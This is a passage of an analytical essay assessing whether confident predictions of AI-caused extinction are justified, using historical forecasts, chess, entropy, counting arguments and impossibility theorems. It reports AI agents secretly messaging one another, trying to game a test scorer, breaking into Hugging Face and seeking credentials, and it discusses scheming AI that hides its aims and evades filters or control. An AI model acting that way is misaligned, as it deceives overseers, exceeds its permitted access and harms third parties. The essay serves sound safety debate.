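An epidemic depends on how people behave, yet some confident warnings about Covid in February 2020 were right. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that only the timing was uncertain. American officials knew of fewer than 100 cases in the country at the time. But almost nobody was immune, and several countries had already failed to contain the disease. If infections double every four days, 1,000 become more than a million in 40 days. By the middle of 2022 over a million Americans had died of Covid.

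A confident prediction can therefore be reliable even when people are able to respond to the danger. When a danger grows that quickly, a response that would have worked in January may be useless in March. Pessimists expect a similar problem with AI. But Messonnier had a long record of past epidemics to draw on, and she predicted that the disease would spread. The final number of deaths was harder to predict because it depended on lockdowns, vaccines and how carefully people behaved.

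The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, was much less successful at predicting what would happen with nuclear weapons. In his December 1960 lecture *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he said governments had two options. They could accept some risk and agree to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with an end to tests. Otherwise the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this second outcome "not a risk but a certainty".

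Snow based his prediction on two things he thought scientists knew: that a dozen or more states could acquire nuclear bombs in perhaps six years, and that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. But neither war nor accident caused a nuclear explosion in the ten years he allowed, or in the half-century after that.

His defenders can reply that his prediction was conditional and that its condition stopped holding. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. But they went on building them, and the world's stock kept growing until the 1980s. An agreement about where to test bombs hardly explains why none were used in war. The conditions of the doom claim are also loosely worded, so it could run into the same difficulty.

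Even if the condition had held, Snow's statistics could not justify his deadline. If the chance of an explosion is 1% each year, one is almost certain eventually, but the cumulative probability takes about 460 years to reach 99%. For it to reach 99% in ten years, the annual chance would have to be about 37%, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high. He was better at predicting what countries could build than what they would do. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but most of the countries that could have built one decided not to.

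Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, made an unconditional prediction. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began. He believed that the population was growing too fast for food production to keep up. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a great many people that decade, but far fewer than hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat when the book came out.

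Ehrlich's mistake is especially relevant to AI because he had considered the human response to famine and dismissed it. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how people would respond, and argue that the response would fail. They have a better reason than he did, since a superintelligence, unlike a famine, might outwit the people trying to stop it. But how well people could resist is still a matter of judgement, and Ehrlich's case shows that an expert can feel sure and still misjudge it badly.

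Other predictions have failed for purely physical reasons. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several other scientists warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could cool the climate far beyond the Gulf and ruin harvests in southern Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky near the fires and made the air beneath it much colder, but the harm they had warned of in Asia did not occur. The smoke could have cooled a whole continent only if sunlight had warmed it enough to lift it into the upper atmosphere, where it could have stayed for months. Most of it stayed lower, where rain could wash it out. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake.

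Many of the warnings about Kuwait described a danger rather than a certainty, so not all of them were failed occurrence claims. But they show that a prediction can go wrong even when nobody's choices affect the mechanism. The physics of smoke was well understood in general, but nobody had tested it on hundreds of burning oil wells. Astronomers did not need a comparable extrapolation for the comet, because gravity acts on a comet near Jupiter just as it does anywhere else.

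### Are these cases a fair sample?

We can't estimate how often predictions of disaster come true from a handful of examples, partly because a warning may change what happens. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings, and each disaster has a 90% chance of happening if people do nothing. People heed half of the warnings, which cuts the chance of those disasters to 10%. Disaster would follow about 45 of the ignored warnings and 5 of the heeded ones, or about 50 in all. The forecaster would appear to have been wrong half the time, even though he judged every danger correctly.

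In a prominent forecast from March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid would kill about 2.2 million people in the United States if nobody did anything to slow it down, which they called unlikely. Far fewer people died, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because people did change their behaviour.

Forecasters can abuse this defence, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning worked. They need evidence that the response prevented the disaster. Programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000 could point to the faults they had found, but a defender of Snow can't show that the test ban stopped any bomb from going off. Ehrlich can't use the defence, because he said that no response would help. Yudkowsky and Soares could use it if governments banned superintelligence and everyone lived, because they predict catastrophe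 only if someone builds it.

People also remember some warnings much better than others. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, Challenger's seals would probably have held, Boisjoly could never have shown that he was right, and few people outside the industry would know his name. Ehrlich is famous because his prediction was so bold and failed so clearly. A pessimist can easily list ignored warnings that came true, as a sceptic can list failed predictions of doom, but we can't learn from either list how often a warning of a given strength is correct.

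To find out how often such predictions come true, someone would have to record every warning of a certain kind before knowing how it turned out. Asteroid monitoring comes close to this. IAWN issues a notice whenever an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, so the misses stay on record. The asteroid Apophis, which is much larger than 2024 YR4, briefly reached 2.7% in 2004, according to ESA, and astronomers later ruled out that impact, as they did for 2024 YR4. Two misses are what one would expect from probabilities of about 3%.

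Nobody has kept this kind of record for forecasts of human extinction. Such a record could never contain a success, because nobody would be left to write it down. The absence of successes is therefore not, in itself, evidence against today's pessimists.

Failed forecasts of extinction are more informative. If a method of predicting extinction were right half the time, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten separate predictions made with it. Ten such failures would therefore be good reason to distrust the method, provided Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence about past dangers. But few people have predicted extinction by the same reasoning as Yudkowsky and Soares, and their own prediction hasn't failed, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Failed predictions by religious prophets or Ehrlich are weak evidence against an argument about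 how engineers train AI.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a good record of forecasting other things would not make pessimists' forecasts of extinction trustworthy. The best forecasters are well calibrated, so events to which they give a 17% chance, for instance, happen about 17% of the time. They achieve this on questions that are answered soon, where they can learn from similar past events and correct their mistakes. P(doom) has no comparable questions and no date on which anyone will settle it. By contrast, if an epidemiologist in early 2020 had thought that Covid killed 10% of the people it infected, when the true figure was about 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the error.

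The essay's objection that no outcome could show a 30% estimate of doom to be wrong goes too far. No single outcome could have refuted the 3.1% impact estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 either, since both a hit and a miss were consistent with it. That estimate was trustworthy because astronomers had calculated many other orbits the same way, and because each new observation of the asteroid could correct it.

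The comet also shows that a forecaster doesn't need to have predicted the same kind of disaster before. Nobody had forecast a collision between a comet and a planet before Chodas and Yeomans did. They could be confident because their method had worked for many comets that hit nothing. Pessimists about AI could build a comparable record before any extinction by predicting how training will shape the aims of each new generation of AI systems and whether attempts to correct them will work. They would have to publish those predictions in advance and be right much more often than optimists who made different ones. Even then, they would be extrapolating from systems that people can still switch off to one that people might be unable to switch off.

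## Can the outcome be predicted when the path to it cannot?

Astronomers could follow Shoemaker-Levy 9 along its whole path to Jupiter. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone, and they don't think they need to. *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their book, separates hard calls, which nobody can make reliably, from easy calls, which are safe even though the details are unknown. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes two of their examples. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up. An ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

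Pessimists argue that the outcome can be predicted even when the path to it cannot. This is their main reply to the complaint that their forecast depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. When an ice cube is dropped in hot water, any particular sequence of molecular collisions is extremely improbable, but the ice melts because almost every sequence ends with water. If almost every path from superintelligence ends in extinction, nobody needs to work out the probability of any one path.

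Yudkowsky and Soares say it is a "very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but that predicting how it would do so is hard. The middle part of their book tells a detailed story of an AI takeover. Quirk worries that readers will find fault with the story and think they have refuted the main claim.

They admit that easy calls can be wrong. In 1972 an airliner broke up about 10,000 metres above Czechoslovakia, and anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die. She survived, and the book cites her survival as a reason for hope.

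### What makes an easy call easy?

Ice melts in warm water because the molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as liquid water than as ice surrounded by slightly warmer water. Physicists express this through entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same to us and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Suppose we put one gram of ice into a large jug of water at 300 kelvin, or 27°C. Melting the ice takes 334 joules of heat. The ice absorbs that heat at 273 kelvin, so its entropy rises by 334/273, or about 1.22 joules per kelvin. The water gives up the same heat at 300 kelvin, so its entropy falls by 334/300, or about 1.11 joules per kelvin. Total entropy rises by about 0.11 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives 8 × 10²¹, so melting multiplies the number of possible arrangements by e to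 the power 8 × 10²¹. The reverse process is less likely by the same factor, a number with more than 10²¹ digits.

Besides counting arrangements, physicists assume that all arrangements with the same energy are equally likely, and more than a century of measurements supports this assumption. They also assume that nothing interferes. Even though ice is rare among the possible arrangements of the water molecules, someone can build a machine that makes it. A freezer in the same kitchen does this every day by pumping heat out of water. Total entropy still rises, because the freezer warms the room.

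We have a different reason for predicting that Stockfish, a chess program, will win. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but we can easily predict the winner. They add that we can learn something about the position from a stronger player's surprising move. If Stockfish gives away a knight for no reason we can see, we should conclude that we have missed something.

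Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, calculated from game results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest ever human rating, at 2882. In 100 games Carlsen could expect to score about one point, probably from two draws. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the exact figure is uncertain, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win the match.

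People can predict that Stockfish will win because they have measured how well it plays and know that its programmers built it to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its aims, but that doesn't tell us what its aims will be. Doom is easy to predict only if a superintelligence is almost certain to achieve its aims and those aims are almost certain to be fatal to us. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would choose to.

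### Would a superintelligence get what it aims at?

There is no rating table for contests between AI and humanity, so people have to extrapolate from narrower contests. Chess shows that skill can make up for a worse starting position. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down. But skill can't make up for every disadvantage. Stockfish, another engine, could never win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

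A newly built superintelligence might also start at a great disadvantage, with no factories or army, while its developers control the power supply. The pessimists can answer that an AI, unlike a chess player, could add to its forces by earning money, recruiting people and copying itself. Both chess players also know all the rules, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that we didn't know was possible. They compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. The comparison is a fair warning against judging a contest by the size of the two sides. But it doesn't show that better technology is enough by itself, because the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

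Stockfish also misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but can't use them to make progress. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White. It rates it as a draw only when its search gets close to the point where the rules end the game, after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, does no better.

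The essay rightly concludes that an AI could defeat us without being better than us at everything, as Stockfish beats everyone without being better at every part of chess. But a much weaker player can avoid defeat by building a fortress, a position that no amount of skill can break through. Humanity's equivalent would be a way of containing an AI that worked however clever the AI was. It would be much harder to know that such a containment system would hold, because a chess player can check a fortress by going through the legal moves, but nobody has a complete list of the moves open to a superintelligence.

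Chaos limits what even a perfect reasoner can predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between discs. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disc. Measuring the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

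People can still play pinball for much longer than 12 bounces, because they watch the ball and correct its course with the flippers. A superintelligence could likewise adjust its plans as events unfold. Chaos would be a bigger obstacle to a plan that has to work without correction, such as a secret attack on all of humanity at once. A slower takeover would leave time for corrections, but it would also give people more time to notice.

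None of this makes humanity likely to win against a superintelligence that had already gathered money, computers and allies. But even a 95% chance that such an AI would get its way is too low to support a 99% forecast of doom. The pessimists need something like the record of games behind chess ratings to support that forecast, but humanity has never faced a superintelligence.

### Are most possible aims fatal?

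Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict a superintelligence's exact aims but easy to predict that they won't be the ones its makers intended. They compare AI training with evolution. Aliens watching our ancestors millions of years ago could have seen that evolution favoured those who ate high-calorie food, but could hardly have predicted that people would come to prefer ice cream to anything those ancestors ate.

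The argument from the number of possible aims goes further:

1. A great many different aims would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Almost all of them would be fatal if a superintelligence pursued them, because it could use the matter and energy that people need for something else.
3. Present training methods don't favour the few aims that would let people live.
4. So a superintelligence built with these methods would almost certainly have a fatal aim.

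Yudkowsky also argues that doom follows from ignorance itself. He says that not knowing whether AI will turn out well or badly doesn't make the chance 50%, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning because it will either win or lose. In his view, if we are truly ignorant, we should spread our belief evenly over everything that could happen, and living people appear in only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of the solar system's atoms. He therefore regards survival, rather than doom, as the bold prediction that needs a special reason. A draft essay, *[Public Draft v0.0] AGI*, also sets out to show that our ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom as long as work on AI's abilities is so far ahead of work on alignment.

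Yudkowsky is right that 50% is not a neutral starting point. But ignorance alone can't justify a forecast of doom, or it would have justified one many times before. In 1950 nobody knew what computers would do to the world, and arrangements of atoms that include living people were as rare among all possible arrangements as they are now. Yet it would have been absurd to conclude that computers would almost certainly wipe us out, because nobody had a reason to think they would rearrange all the matter within reach.

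The pessimist's argument requires that a superintelligence would rearrange matter on a vast scale. The pessimist must therefore know a good deal about the AI's power while knowing almost nothing about its aims. This is consistent, since we can know that a lorry is heavy and fast without knowing where the driver is going. But the outcome then depends on how an AI gets its aims, and engineers have some influence over that.

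### Does training pick aims at random?

Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims during training so that it can pursue them later, sets out an argument that counts possible AIs. A schemer could have almost any long-term aim, whereas an AI that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific ones. There are therefore more possible schemers, which makes scheming more likely, other things equal. In response, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks the assumption that training is like drawing from a hat.

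Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a case where we know the outcome. Researchers trained a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network was trained on only 992 of the problems. The number of ways to answer all 100 million while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but such networks do learn to solve problems they weren't trained on.

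Neural networks can reach bad solutions, but ordinary training can avoid them without any information about where they are. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but did no better than chance (50%) on new ones. Bad networks of this kind lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

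A simple formula shows what the count leaves out:

odds of a safe aim = (number of safe aims ÷ number of fatal aims) × (chance that training picks a given safe aim ÷ chance that it picks a given fatal one)

If only one aim in a trillion is safe, but training is a trillion times as likely to pick any given safe aim as any given fatal one, the odds are even. Every arrangement of the molecules in the jug is equally likely, so counting arrangements is enough to predict the outcome. For the network that learned to add, wrong solutions outnumbered right ones by a factor with hundreds of millions of digits, but training favored the right ones strongly enough to overcome this. Nobody knows how much more or less likely training is to give a superintelligence any given safe aim than any given fatal one.

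In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the pessimists' argument to one that creationists use. Creationists calculate that almost none of the possible proteins would work, and conclude that evolution could never have found the ones that do. But natural selection doesn't choose proteins at random.

Even the first ratio depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a line at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equal-sided triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The chance is one in three if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, one in two if we choose its distance from the centre, and one in four if we choose its midpoint. "At random" has no single meaning until we say how the line is chosen, and the same is true of choosing an AI's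 aims at random.

A commenter replied that almost any sensible list of aims would contain very few that are good for people. The post's author answered that perhaps almost none of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Yet clever animals often have legs, because evolution selects for legs. We don't know how hard it is to train an AI in a way that selects just as strongly for leaving people alive.

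Earlier in the discussion, the same commenter had offered what they called the first numbers that came to mind. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in a number with 10,000 digits, and guessed that learning from human writing might raise it to about 20% and further training to about 50%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even someone who defends the original count gets the final probability almost entirely from an estimate of how training changes the odds.

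### Can the pessimists repair the count?

Hubinger and another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, think Belrose and Pope criticised the wrong count. They say we should count the possible settings of the network's billions of numbers, because many more settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Unlike the original count, this one explains why networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is far simpler than a list of mostly wrong answers.

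Training could still favour schemers. Another commenter argues that if an AI is capable enough, almost any aim will lead it to behave perfectly in training, because good behaviour is the best way to get the chance to pursue that aim later. Training could not then select between those aims. Specifying "some aim or other" also takes less information than specifying helpfulness in particular. The commenter admits that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its false account, but thinks this might make very little difference.

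This is a much better argument than the simple count, but it assumes that the AI can plan and deceive before training has settled its aims. If training makes an AI fairly helpful while it is still too weak to scheme, it may have no strange aim to protect by the time it can scheme. The pessimist's conclusion therefore depends on whether abilities or aims develop first, which we can't learn by counting.

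In a 2023 study of how AI systems learn the wrong goals, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. In this game, training produced the wrong aim, as the pessimists would expect, but a small change to the training was enough to correct it.

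The researchers could make that change because they knew what the AI had confused. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. An AI might behave differently only when it has a real chance to take over, and nobody can safely include that situation in training.

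Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance of scheming emerging on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't make it that unlikely. They do give some evidence that networks tend towards simpler behaviour than scheming, though it comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. A claim of 99.9% safety needs a tested theory of how training shapes aims just as much as a claim of 99% doom does.

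### What did OpenAI's agents want?

People can at least study the aims of existing AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

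OpenAI had given the agents exercises in breaking into software and told them to use one particular weakness in each. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are like this. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. Many agents gave more than one reason.

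| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To explore because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting in detail and found that the AI systems they used for analysis made mistakes. It is clearer that, although the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, most wanted to pass the test and thought the attack would help.

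They didn't need to attack anyone. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the answers to their exercises without solving them. They expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got that way. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers. They were highly capable but still misread their situation, as Stockfish does when it faces a fortress.

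A pessimist can point out that OpenAI wanted honest attempts at the exercises and got agents that would break into another company to pass. OpenAI also failed to keep the agents apart, although they were far from superintelligent. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in gaining computers or login details, which pessimists have long expected because such resources are useful for almost any aim.

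A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, which is hardly a random draw from a vast space of aims. It is one of the least surprising aims for a system to have if its makers trained it by scoring its work. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of a public model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to a company statement in Defense One (2026), a model's tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions.

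A hundredfold drop in the rate of break-ins is less reassuring when there are many agents. If one task in 1,000 led to a break-in during testing and one in 100,000 did in normal use, ten million tasks in normal use would still lead to 100 break-ins.

The incident is strong evidence that training doesn't reliably give AI the aims its makers intend, but weaker evidence that the resulting aims would be fatal in a superintelligence. An AI that cared only about its score might take control of the scorer and get rid of anyone who could interfere, or it might stop as soon as it had full marks. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Cotra has warned that another jump of this kind could be very dangerous, and says that in many ways the investigators have "only scratched the surface" of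 what the agents did and why.

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that before the attack, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June agents found a way to gain administrator access to the internal software store they were using to pass messages. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, paused a number of evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages. It let experiments restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using the new copy to exchange messages again. A pessimist can argue that this shows blocking one route helps little if the agents still want to cheat. A sceptic can reply that these repairs were to the software and not to the agents' training, so they provide little evidence about whether better training could change what the agents want.

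### Can researchers correct the aims they find?

An August 2026 study gives the optimists better evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers. The systems had to find training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in another AI, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round its safety rules. The other AI also had to stay about as capable as before.

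The best methods greatly reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to design a method for the same tests, and the best automated methods beat theirs. The comparison somewhat favoured the automated researchers, because the people had to propose a method in one go. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that people can't influence what training produces, and they suggest that alignment research could speed up as AI improves.

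The pessimists can point to the word "well-characterized" in the title. Researchers already had public tests for all ten problems, so the automated researchers knew what to fix and could measure their progress. Pessimists most fear faults that an AI hides. A method that improves test scores might make an AI better behaved, or it might make the AI better at passing tests, which is what OpenAI's agents spent days trying to do in July. The results on the unused test and in longer conversations make the second explanation less likely for these models, but they can't rule it out for a system that is much better at recognising when people are testing it. A model 4.7 times larger is also a small step compared with the gap between today's systems and a superintelligence.

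*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could mislead people even if the AI doing it had no wish to deceive them. Much alignment work has no clear right answer, and people find it hard to check whether an AI has done it well. The results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI had noticed. Developers would then build a more powerful system in the false belief that they knew how to make it safe.

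A harder experiment would come closer to settling the disagreement. One team could train an AI to have a hidden aim, then ask automated researchers to find and remove it without telling them what it was or giving them a test for it. If the researchers kept succeeding as the models became more capable, that would count heavily against the doom claim. Repeated failure would give the pessimists some of the evidence they need about AI aims, which the examples of melting ice and Stockfish can't provide.

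## Can doom be shown by proving that safety is impossible?

If someone proved that no superintelligence can be safe, pessimists would not have to predict how training shapes an AI's aims. Their forecast of disaster would rest on ruling out safety, so it might be as secure as the physicists' results.

Yampolskiy argues this way when he compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A patent examiner can reject such a machine without finding the faulty part, because the law of conservation of energy applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Suppose an inventor hangs weights on hinged arms around a wheel, so that the weights on one side always hang further out and seem to pull the wheel round. A 2 kg weight releases about 20 joules for every metre it falls and needs the same amount for every metre it rises. After a full turn every weight is back where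 it started, so the wheel has gained no energy. Extra arms or springs don't help, because they return no more energy than they take in.

Failed attempts alone could never have shown that perpetual motion is impossible, only that nobody had achieved it yet. The blogger slashframe points out in *AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion* that inventors spent 700 years on the problem and kept getting encouraging results, such as flywheels that spun for longer. Such progress doesn't show that a goal is possible. To show that safe superintelligence is impossible, pessimists would need a general law that forbids it.

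Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a proof that safety is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes him as saying that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about "every possible mind design", which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky adds that when he calls something impossible, he means he can't see a way to do it. In *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, he says that alignment is difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". He would even settle for a powerful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, if it could carry out some pivotal engineering task.

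Yampolskiy argues for the stronger claim that the problem of controlling AI has no solution, and he offers mathematical proofs where he can. He draws on a theorem about computer programs and on the way small risks add up over time.

### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do. The theorem covers questions like whether a program will ever produce a harmful output, but not questions about the program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

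Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows why with an example. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a bank's safe. We could take any program that stops if it solves a puzzle, and add a final instruction to open the safe. The new program would open the safe only if the original one stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

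One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can certify that it is safe.

Several writers apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy survey many impossibility theorems and find that some are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions, but they conclude that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees of security.

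In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to AI that rewrites itself. He shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He argues that supervision by a second AI wouldn't solve the problem, because any AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one and need its own supervisor.

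These results still allow people to prove that particular programs are safe. Yampolskiy accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified. Each of the board's nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ (19,683) arrangements, and a computer can check them all. He also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs. Engineers can choose to build a program whose behaviour they can prove, rather than having to judge any program they are given.

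*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods engineers might use. They can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting with components proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. If a system is certain to finish its calculation, they can also add a filter that checks each output against a definition of acceptable behaviour and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless output.

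A system that rewrites itself can also stay within a proven limit. A heating controller might change its own rules every night but have to send its commands through a separate device that it cannot alter and that never sets the target temperature above 25°C. Nobody can say what the rules will be in ten years, but the target will never be 26°C. Yampolskiy told a conference in Seoul in September 2026 that real control of advanced AI would require people to predict its specific actions (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). The heating controller shows that people can sometimes guarantee a limit without being able to make such predictions.

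Pessimists can reply that harm to humanity is much harder to define than a temperature. Melo and colleagues agree that defining acceptable behaviour is the main practical difficulty with their filter. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when a program runs a language model in a loop as an agent, because the filter judges only one output at a time. Checking every possible input is also infeasible, because a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence might also bypass the filter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks Yampolskiy's argument into premises, includes his claim that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code elsewhere.

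These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will prove a superintelligence safe. But the lack of a proof of safety is not a proof of danger. With nine people in the goods lift, the engineer can't guarantee that the load is within the limit, but that doesn't mean the lift is overloaded. Compare two claims:

- No algorithm can correctly decide, for every superintelligence, whether it is safe.
- Every superintelligence is unsafe.

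A proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a superintelligence is safe would contradict the claim that every superintelligence is unsafe. If they were all unsafe, an algorithm that always answered "unsafe" would be right every time. The proof would therefore show that at least one possible superintelligence is safe. That would be little comfort if engineers couldn't find it, but whether they can depends on how they design and train AI, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

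People can also be confident that a program is safe even when they can't prove it. Most mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, so they should be almost sure that Pérez-Acle's program will never open the safe. He stresses that his theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. From simulations that included 2.2 million random programs, he concludes that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general. A pessimist can answer that a scheming superintelligence might build such a program, but this assumes that the AI wants to deceive people, so the argument again depends on the AI's aims.

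Yampolskiy's public statements do not always distinguish unproven safety from proven danger. In The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says*, he says he has found no proof that people can control AI, then warns of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Read literally, even that is weaker than the doom claim, because an event with the potential to cause a catastrophe might not cause one. He adds that the outcome could be prosperity or extinction.

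### Does a small risk become a certainty?

Yampolskiy's better argument for near-certainty is that AI would have to stay safe forever. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he accepted that people could keep up with improving AI for a while, but not indefinitely. Defenders have to protect against every possible attack, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He says safety requires writing the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

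Suppose that disaster has the same probability p every year and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of at least one disaster by year n is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this is 63% after a century and 99% after about 458 years.

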